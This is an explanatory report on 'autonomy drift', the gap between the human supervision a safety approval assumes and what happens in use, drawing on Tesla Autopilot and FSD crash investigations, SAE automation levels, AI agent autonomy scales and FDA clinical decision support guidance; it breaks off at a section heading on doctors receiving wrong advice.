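# How automated systems come to be used with more autonomy than their approval assumed

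## What an approval assumes about the person in charge

Autonomy drift occurs when an automated system comes to run more independently than it did when someone judged it safe, and no one reassesses it. Most automated systems go into use on the understanding that a person will do part of the work. A driver watches the road while the car steers, a doctor checks what the diagnostic software recommends, and an office worker approves the steps of an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages). If that person does less, the system in effect does more, and the original judgement may no longer hold. Software updates can cause this drift, and so can feeding a tool's output into a larger process. It can also happen without any change to the software, as it seems to have done before a fatal crash in California in 2018.

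On the morning of 23 March that year, a software engineer was driving his Tesla Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View. Autopilot, Tesla's suite of driver-assistance functions, was steering and controlling the speed. At one interchange, an exit lane leaves the highway on the left, and a paved wedge called the gore separates the two roads, with a concrete barrier at its far end. About six seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered left into the gore. The driver did not steer back or brake. The car sped up from about 62 to 71 mph and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier, which had been wrecked in an earlier crash. The driver died in hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a game had been open in the foreground on his phone. It gave the probable cause as Autopilot's steering error and the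 driver's lack of response, which it attributed to likely distraction by the game and to overreliance on Autopilot.

The driver knew about the error. The car's log shows that on 19 March, four days earlier, Autopilot steered left at what appears to be the same place, and he steered back within two seconds. He texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The log also records a similar correction on 27 February. The software did not change between 19 and 23 March. A service centre had installed the firmware on 12 March, and all 13 of Tesla's attempts to send a newer version over the air had failed. So the car made much the same mistake twice in a week with the same software, and only the driver's response was different.

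The logs contain no GPS positions, though, so the NTSB inferred where the earlier events happened from the driver's routine. The phone logs also show the game running during his commute every day that week, including 19 March, so he had more likely been supervising only in part for some time than grown careless during the week. Partial supervision would have been enough to catch the error on one day but not on another. On the last trip, the car sensed no pressure from his hands on the wheel for 34 percent of the time Autopilot was on.

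### Assurance and the human premise

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator, a customer or the developer has to accept it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual process. Engineers list the ways the whole system could cause harm, derive safety requirements from that list, assign the requirements to components, and then test whether each component meets its requirements in a specified environment. The result is an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and the assumptions it rests on.

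The claim is therefore conditional. Many of the conditions concern the operational design domain, the circumstances in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather or patient group. Once a system leaves that domain, Hodge and colleagues write, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees still hold. Other conditions come from the intended use (the "intended purpose" in EU law), meaning the use for which the maker offers the system and for which it was assessed. Tesla's on-screen text for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, included both kinds. It restricted the function to highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and it told the driver to use it only while paying attention, with hands on the wheel and ready to take over.

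An engineer's safety argument for lane-keeping might claim that a car is no more dangerous with the function on than with it off. The evidence would include test drives showing how often the car stays in its lane, and a list of known failures, such as those caused by faded markings or an odd junction. These failures would be enough to defeat the claim, so the argument also needs the premise that an attentive driver will notice the car leaving its lane and steer it back. Without that premise, the conclusion no longer follows, even though every test result is still true.

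Regulators and investigators state this premise openly. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two crashes that killed three people in 2024, describes partial automation as resting on "an understanding that the driver performs the rest of the driving task", which includes spotting the automation's failures. The NTSB found overreliance on the automation in both crashes. NHTSA (2022), the US road safety regulator, wrote in a letter to Tesla that the driver of a partially automated car must remain "fully and continuously engaged".

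A premise this important needs evidence, and in the same letter NHTSA asked for the studies that justified how long Tesla let drivers keep their hands off the wheel before warning them. In the Mountain View car, the limit was three minutes when following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph. The fatal sequence took six seconds. Tesla had put more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits in the owner's manual, and it later shortened the delay, but warnings are poor evidence that drivers follow them.

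"Approval" is a loose word for what happened here. The NTSB calls the federal approach to automated vehicles nonregulatory, and it faulted NHTSA for having no way to verify that makers build in the proper safeguards. The safety argument for Autopilot was thus largely Tesla's own. The NTSB also pressed NHTSA to look at foreseeable misuse, meaning use that a maker did not intend but could have expected from ordinary human behaviour. An argument that relies on people following the instructions, when the maker has good reason to expect that many will not, has a bad premise from the start. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish this from a premise that was sound at first and became wrong later.

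### Three ways of classifying autonomy

Saying that a system has more autonomy than before requires a scale, and the best-known one comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) divides driving automation into six levels according to what the person and the system each do while the function is on.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
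|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises at all times |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches for hazards and supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain | Need not supervise, but must take over on request or after an evident failure |
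| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and reaches a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The most important step here is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the driver's duty to supervise ends. A car that steers very well is still Level 2 if its driver has to watch for whatever it fails to recognise. Autopilot in the Mountain View car was a Level 2 system.

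According to SAE International, a Level 2 car does not become a Level 3 car when its driver stops watching. Levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured", and they express what the manufacturer designed the function to do. The design and the instructions together determine the person's role, whatever the person actually does. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the "fallback-ready user", the one who is supposed to take over. Similarly, a prototype Level 4 car does not drop to Level 2 because a test driver is watching over it.

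A system's level depends on its design, and use alone cannot change it. SAE International points out that no complete set of tests could establish a function's level from the outside. And if a Level 2 car became Level 3 when its driver stopped supervising, his duty to supervise would disappear as soon as he failed in it. A manufacturer can still mislabel a function, for example by calling it Level 4 when it sometimes needs a remote person as its fallback, which makes it Level 3. The rule that use cannot change a level has consequences wherever lawmakers write these levels into statutes. It also leaves the car industry's main vocabulary without a term for a Level 2 car that nobody is supervising.

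An older scheme, less tied to cars, comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Choosing an action has ten levels of automation. At level one the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six the human has a limited time to veto, and at level ten the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

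Going stage by stage shows where the human contributes. For example, clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. A program of this kind that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans would automate much of the analysis and none of the treatment. One radiologist might read the scan first and then compare her reading with the marks, while her colleague looks only where the marks are. They use the same product, but for the second radiologist it does nearly all of the analysis. Parasuraman and his co-authors would count this as complacency. In their model, complacency is a consequence for designers to weigh when they choose a level of automation, and it does not change the level itself.

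For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate them with a single agent, with fixed tools, and a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, and the agent summarises a report or suggests a search when asked.
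- As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. There may be no way to take over directly.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
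- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Because the model and the tools stay the same throughout, the example illustrates Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the scheme for regulated settings and adds a separate scale for agency. According to the paper, high autonomy can be workable even under strict compliance rules if the agent has read-only access, because its unsupervised mistakes then cannot alter any system of record.

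Here too, the level of autonomy depends on the design. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so a user who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as an approver. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at that level, but the autonomy certificates they propose would cover the agent's behaviour, not its users' attention. Applications of the scheme have the same limit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only agents that reached at least the collaborator level. It documented 30 of them from public information and correspondence with developers, without experiments on how the agents behave, so it shows what level of autonomy a product offers but not how closely anyone watches it.

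### Assured level, effective level and drift

None of the three schemes has a name for the gap between design and practice, so this report uses working terms. The **assured level** is the division of work between person and system that the approval or safety argument assumed. The **effective level** is the division of work in actual use. **Autonomy drift** is a rise of the effective level above the assured level without a new assessment.

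For the Mountain View car, a Tesla, the assured level was Level 2, with a driver who watches the road and corrects the steering. In the last six seconds the effective level was closer to Level 3 or 4, because nobody was supervising. Drift of this kind gives a system the responsibilities of a higher level without the equipment to meet them. A Level 3 system recognises that it is reaching its limits and asks the person to take over in good time, and a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The Tesla could do neither, and the NTSB found that it steered into the gore without giving any alert.

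Unlike the assured level, the effective level varies between users, and from day to day for the same user, as the events of 19 and 23 March show. A whole fleet or hospital would have a distribution of effective levels, and an average could hide a minority of users who never check anything. The effective level can also be lower than the assured level, as when a clinician redoes all of the software's work by hand, which may waste money but is not drift.

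Developers have begun to study directly how much autonomy their systems have in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions, including some with the company's coding agent Claude Code, to measure how much autonomy people grant and how that changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest stretches of unattended work nearly doubled within three months. The rise was steady, with no jumps at new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the whole explanation. How long an agent runs is only a rough sign of how closely someone supervises it, but it is information about use that no specification would contain.

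A decline in the model's accuracy is easy to confuse with drift. Hodge and colleagues describe a common cause, covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night. The system gets worse, though the person may be as careful as ever. In drift like that at Mountain View, the person contributes less while the system works as well as before. This needs a different instrument, because a monitor that checks the model's inputs for unfamiliar data would receive the same picture of the road whether or not the driver was looking at it.

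The other is an increase in autonomy that somebody assessed first. If a carmaker redesigns a Level 2 function so that it requests a takeover in time, tests it with drivers who are not watching, and makes a new safety argument from the results, the assured level rises with the effective one. Drivers may then behave exactly as they do in a case of drift, but someone has checked whether the system is safe when they are not watching.

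### What lost supervision costs

How much drift matters depends on two quantities. Let *e* be the system's harmful error rate, the share of its outputs that would do harm if nobody stepped in. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the supervising person notices and corrects in time. The harm that gets through is then

harm rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose that at approval the system makes a harmful error once in 1,000 outputs and the person in charge catches nine out of ten of them. The harm rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A few years later the developer has halved the error rate, but the person in charge now catches only two errors in ten. The harm rate is now 0.0005 × 0.8, or 4 in 10,000, which is four times the rate at approval even though the system makes half as many errors.

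| | *e* | *d* | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Later, with half the errors | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Break-even | 1 in 8,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| With a twentieth of the errors | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 25,000 |

To keep the harm rate the same, *e* would have had to fall eightfold, because the share of errors that people miss rose from 0.1 to 0.8. The better the supervision was at the start, the more the system must improve to make up for the loss of that supervision. If people caught 99 errors in 100 and then stopped checking altogether, the error rate would have to fall a hundredfold. If they caught only half at first and now catch two in ten, halving the error rate more than makes up the difference, and the harm rate falls from 5 to 4 in 10,000.

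So drift can be harmless or even leave people safer, as in the last row of the table. A user who stops checking a system that is almost never wrong may be making a reasonable choice. But without a new assessment, nobody knows which row applies. Developers tend to have good figures for *e* because they can test the system without its users. Measuring *d* requires watching people at work, and a person's own record is a poor guide to it. The Mountain View driver, for example, had caught the error at that interchange at least twice.

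The formula counts all harmful errors alike, although the ones people miss may be the worst. It also assumes that the person only ever helps, but Feng and colleagues note that on very complex material, a user's intervention may introduce mistakes the agent alone would have avoided. In that case, less intervention is a benefit that *e* and *d* do not measure. Finally, the formula treats *e* and *d* as independent. If a developer removes the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and *d* will fall even among people who try as hard as before. A more familiar possibility is that people who rarely see a system fail stop looking for failures, so the fall in *e* itself lowers *d*.

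## How drivers come to supervise less than the approval requires

A driver who watches a lane-keeping system closely will find nothing to correct on most trips. After some weeks, a glance at the phone seems harmless, and so does a longer one. The car may have a monitor meant to detect inattention, but if it accepts weak signs of attention, such as slight pressure on the steering wheel, a driver can satisfy it while thinking about something else. The lapse does no harm until the car meets a hazard it cannot handle. Then the car carries on as before, and the driver reacts late or not at all.

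### A crash in 2016 and an inquiry that found no defect trend

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver of the Tesla died. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, but he neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was raising the set speed to 74 mph. The car's automatic emergency braking did not react either. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers about their emergency braking, and none said it had designed the system for crossing traffic, so only the driver could have prevented the crash.

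The car's monitor checked for contact with the controls, such as small forces on the steering wheel or use of the turn signal. If it detected none for a period that depended on speed, road and traffic, it showed a visual alert. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a more insistent one 10 seconds later, and the car began to slow down five seconds after that. So half a minute could pass between the first alert and any change in the car's speed, while the trailer was in view for about seven seconds. A monitor this slow might keep a driver attentive over a whole trip, but it could not get an inattentive driver to respond in time to a particular hazard. It also did not track where the driver was looking.

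NHTSA used a 2012 General Motors study to judge how long drivers look away from the road. Most glances away lasted three seconds or less, both with adaptive cruise control alone and with lane centring added. Drivers may have taken long glances slightly more often with perfect lane centring than with an imperfect version, which would be expected if people supervise a system less when it gives them less to correct.

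NHTSA closed its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and NHTSA judged that the company appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk from such misuse. Tesla had also just added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver failed to respond to the alerts. Most of the crashes NHTSA reviewed had developed in less than three or four seconds, so prolonged distraction did not seem to be the usual cause. NHTSA called distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed, and that manufacturers have a responsibility to "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

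The decision relied heavily on what Tesla had built and what its engineers had considered. There was still little evidence of how people behaved in these cars, and the inquiry covered only 43,781 of them.

### What 956 crashes showed

The next investigation, EA22-002, had much more evidence. It began with crashes at scenes where first responders were working, and by the time it closed in April 2024 it covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) is its closing summary. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported through August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They examined 446 in detail, using event data recorders, logs and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, which were more recent, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some.

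They set 489 crashes aside, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, where Tesla recommended against using Autopilot.
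- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car left its lane with cruise control still on.

The frontal crashes are the clearest evidence that drivers were not supervising. They killed 14 people, in 13 fatal crashes, and injured 49. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these crashes, all from the detailed review.

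| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109, then, the driver had at least five seconds. Few drivers seem to have used that time. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered that late. One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one at Williston seven years before. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

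These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement. But the monitor tested for hands on the wheel, while the safety argument depended on a driver who would see a trailer and brake. The effective level had risen well above the assured level, and the car had no other instrument that might have detected the change.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier", because it combined a weak check on the driver with a system that people could use very freely. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver adjusted the steering by hand and then resumed by itself, whereas in a Tesla the wheel resisted and Autosteer switched off. Small corrections are part of supervising, and making them awkward gives drivers a reason to stop. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which in its view suggests that the driver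 is not in control.

These numbers come from crashes, so they leave out most cases where a driver noticed a hazard in time. Nobody knows how many errors drivers caught, so we can't calculate the detection rate from them. The analysis also has no comparison group of people driving by hand, some of whom also fail to brake before hitting things. It does show that many drivers had time to act and didn't, and that the monitor classified them as engaged.

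NHTSA began both inquiries from the premise that Autopilot needs a driver's constant attention. In 2017 it mostly assessed Tesla's precautions, and in 2024 it could examine hundreds of crashes to see whether those precautions had worked. By then Tesla had recalled the cars, conceding that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

### Following the same drivers for a month

Crash files contain little about how a driver's attention declined over time. To study this, researchers have to follow the same people from their first days with a system. Ian Reagan and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, a research body that US insurers fund) and MIT, did this in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). They lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system,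 and ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. The researchers looked for signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone.

At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. These ratios are rough because the trial had only ten drivers, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. But unlike the crash data, the trial compares the same drivers at the start and after a month.

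In a later IIHS trial, which Alexandra Mueller and colleagues published in 2024, fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car's attention monitor gave them 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. As the weeks went by, they let fewer of the warnings escalate, but around the time of the warnings they looked away from the road and did other things more often than at first. They seem to have learned what the monitor required, which was less than supervising the car requires.

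The best-known contrary result comes from an MIT study by Lex Fridman and colleagues, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They put cameras in Tesla owners' cars and recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving with Autopilot, which the owners used for about a third of their miles. The researchers examined thousands of occasions on which drivers took back control, and concluded that the drivers had stayed vigilant enough to deal with difficult situations. The owners were early adopters who knew about the cameras, so they may have been more careful than most. The software of those years also needed frequent correction, which alone may have kept them alert. If so, the result is compatible with the later trials and suggests that attention could fall as the software improves.

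These trials were all too short to show what happens after a year or two, and too small to find the rare drivers who stop watching altogether and may account for much of the harm.

### Sleeping drivers and a prompt to the drowsy

Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla product that obeys traffic signals, makes turns and works on city streets but is still a Level 2 system. Tesla now monitors the driver mainly with a cabin camera, where earlier versions relied on input at the steering wheel. The camera is better in principle because it can detect where the driver is looking. InsideEVs reports that critics faulted a May 2025 update for scaling back the eye tracking, while some owners complained of constant alerts when they were fully focused on the road. More lenient monitoring reduces the false alarms that annoy careful drivers, but it also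 misses more careless ones.

Some owners now leave most of their driving to FSD. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimated that he relied on it about 95 percent of the time. His score for braking and acceleration in the Uber app had risen from 70 to 98 percent. Nothing in his account suggests that he had stopped watching, and a driver can use FSD all day and supervise it well. But he has to supervise it for many more hours than someone who uses it only for occasional motorway trips, and the car rarely makes a mistake that would show him why he needs to.

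Some drivers have stopped supervising. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) adds that drivers in California had received 13 citations. One owner told NBC that he naps with FSD on and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the software has improved.

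This is a clear description of drift, but it comes from one man. We cannot tell from the videos how common the behaviour is, because people post what is striking, some clips may be staged, and 43 is a tiny number compared with the millions of cars that can run FSD. A Wyoming owner who had dozed off by accident, however, told Fedore (2026), in *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, that the car "sees you dozing off, and it does wake you up". His account is compatible with the videos, since a monitor could wake most drivers who fall asleep and still miss the ones who were filmed.

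Tesla also shows a more puzzling message to drivers its cars have identified as sleepy. Landymore, in *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode*, quotes it as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the sleeping drivers in September 2026 and said the prompt raises "a fundamentally different safety question". He has a point, because the people in the videos chose to depart from Tesla's instructions, whereas here Tesla is suggesting FSD to someone its car has just found to be in poor condition to supervise it.

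There is a case for the prompt, because a sleepy person driving by hand is dangerous too. For the few miles to the next rest area, a car that holds its lane might well be safer than one that drifts out of it. IIHS sees a use for driver assistance here, but its example in *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* is lane departure warning, which wakes the driver and leaves him driving. FSD takes over the steering, which removes much of what might have kept him awake. Whether the prompt prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how often drowsy drivers then fall asleep and how often FSD errs while they do, which Tesla would be in the best position to find out.

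Older drivers may supervise too little from the first day, rather than gradually. Rose (2026) reports in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* that some use Tesla's FSD to stay on the road longer. Tesla has encouraged this by telling older people that the system "can give you back your freedom" and, in July 2026, by posting a video of a 93-year-old woman who takes road trips with it. A lawyer quoted in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said that those who would gain most from such a car "are often the ones least able to supervise one". Slow reactions or poor eyesight are a reason to want FSD, but they also lower the rate at which drivers detect its errors. FSD may still be safer for some of these drivers than driving unaided, but the existing safety argument depends on a capable supervisor, so they would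 need a separate one.

### The open investigations

NHTSA has two open defect investigations of FSD, and both raise the question of what even a careful supervisor could do. The first began in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars, and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It followed more than 50 reports, including six of crashes after a Tesla ran a red light. Four of those crashes caused injuries. NHTSA intends to examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If a car stops at a red light and then drives into the junction before it changes, the driver may have only a second or so to understand what is happening.

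The other investigation is about poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and the car is supposed to detect when glare or dust impairs their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had either not detected the problem or had given no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla has since worked on an update to the detection software, which by its own analysis might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that EA22-002 had reached, and it now covers 3.2 million cars.

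The detection rate *d* in the formula for harm depends on the car as well as the driver. It falls when drivers stop watching, and also when the system's errors come too suddenly for even an attentive driver to catch. Only the first case is drift; in the second, the original safety argument relied too heavily on human supervision.

### Tesla's position and its figures

Tesla has consistently maintained that the driver is responsible. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of its owner's manual requires "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel, and the company has said that its systems "are not autonomous driving systems". Its public statements have been less careful. The Associated Press reported that an NHTSA official emailed Tesla in May 2024, asking it to "revisit its communications" because it was publicly telling people that its cars could drive themselves. Four former employees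 told Reuters (2026) that staff had mapped routes and trained the software on specific hazards before certain events to make the technology appear more capable than it was. Drivers' beliefs about a system affect how closely they watch it, and those beliefs probably come more from videos than from the manual.

The company also argues from crash rates. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one for every 702,000 miles for US drivers in general. The comparison is poor because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and because Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla also typically counts only crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off. In 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded, according to NHTSA.

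In the 2017 inquiry, NHTSA calculated from Tesla's data that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after the cars received Autosteer. The rate covered all miles, whether or not anyone was using Autopilot, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation. Quality Control Systems, a research firm that obtained the data through a lawsuit, reported in 2019 that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up by 59 percent. That group is small and unrepresentative, so the increase does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, but NHTSA's original claim now has little support.

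Even a very low crash rate would not show whether drivers are supervising, because drivers might be catching the car's errors or the car might be making very few. Tesla's customers may well be safer with the system on, but if many of them have stopped watching, Tesla would have to justify the product by its error rate alone.

### A crash that was not drift

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode. The crash appears to be an example of a driver supervising less than the approval requires. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 involving Teslas and driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

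Before a fatal crash, a Tesla driver using Full Self-Driving (FSD) overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, the NTSB found from the car's data (ABC News, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*, 2026). The car hit a house at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is not known why he pressed the pedal, and he may have been confused about what the car was doing.

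On the facts so far, though, the Katy crash is not a case of autonomy drift, because the driver took control of the speed himself and accelerated. Better supervision of FSD would not have helped. A tally of crashes "with self-driving engaged" would still include this one, along with many of the 165 that the EA22-002 investigators set aside because another vehicle was at fault. Counting cases of drift requires finding out, for each crash, what the car did wrong and how long the driver had to notice.

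## How clinicians come to accept advice they were meant to check

The maker of a Level 2 car assumes an attentive driver when it argues that the car is safe. US law relies on clinicians in a similar way. It exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation if clinicians can check the advice for themselves, so a regulator may never assess the software. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tested how well doctors do this checking, mostly by giving them advice that was wrong.

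### When the doctor's review replaces the regulator's

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out four criteria. Software must meet all of them to stay outside the legal definition of a device:

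1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as an electrocardiogram.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
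4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Under the first criterion, programs that mark polyps during a colonoscopy or suspicious areas on a mammogram are always devices. The exemption is meant for software that works from information already in the record, such as a program that compares a kidney patient's diagnosis and test results with treatment guidelines and lists the options. If such a program meets all four criteria, FDA does not regulate it as a device, and the main safeguard against a bad recommendation is the clinician who reads it. At the assured level, the program suggests and the clinician decides after looking at the reasons.

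Two of FDA's examples show that the fourth criterion depends on what a clinician would be able to read. Both programs use a database of clinical studies to produce a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program identifies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient, so it can fall outside the definition of a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

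FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and that the output show when information about the patient is missing. Much of this can go into the labelling, and developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can follow it. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides, so a product could remain exempt even in a hospital where nobody opens a study report. Similarly, a car's SAE International driving level does not change when the driver stops watching.

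### What the January 2026 guidance says about haste

FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Lawyers disagreed about how it treats two of the agency's older concerns, automation bias and time-critical decisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says FDA removed its discussion of both and so widened the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says automation bias moved to the fourth criterion, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software has not changed.

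As Cooley and Covington say, the guidance moves time pressure and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. FDA writes that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). It adds that the bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras confirm that time pressure still counts under the fourth criterion.

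FDA caused some of the confusion itself. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the 6 January version still had a reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The reissue deleted a reference of this kind. Even now, the examples of urgent software, such as a sepsis alarm, give the third and fourth criteria together as the reason it is a device, though it is a device either way.

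FDA has still not defined "time-critical", as Covington points out, though its examples give some idea. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can go unregulated, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

The first of those programs benefits from the larger change in the new guidance. FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific answer instead of a set of options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. According to the National Law Review commentary, the agency does not explain how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. Doctors have to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation as it stands, so it seems plausible that they will check a single recommendation less.

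The rule on urgency also applies to the intended task, but a doctor can be in a hurry with any tool. A doctor with a full waiting room may spend only ten seconds on a recommendation from a program made for planning long-term treatment. Or she may consult the program about a patient who is deteriorating in front of her, a use its developer never intended. In both cases she has too little time for the review that the exemption assumes, but her haste does not by itself make the program a device.

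### Doctors who receive wrong advice

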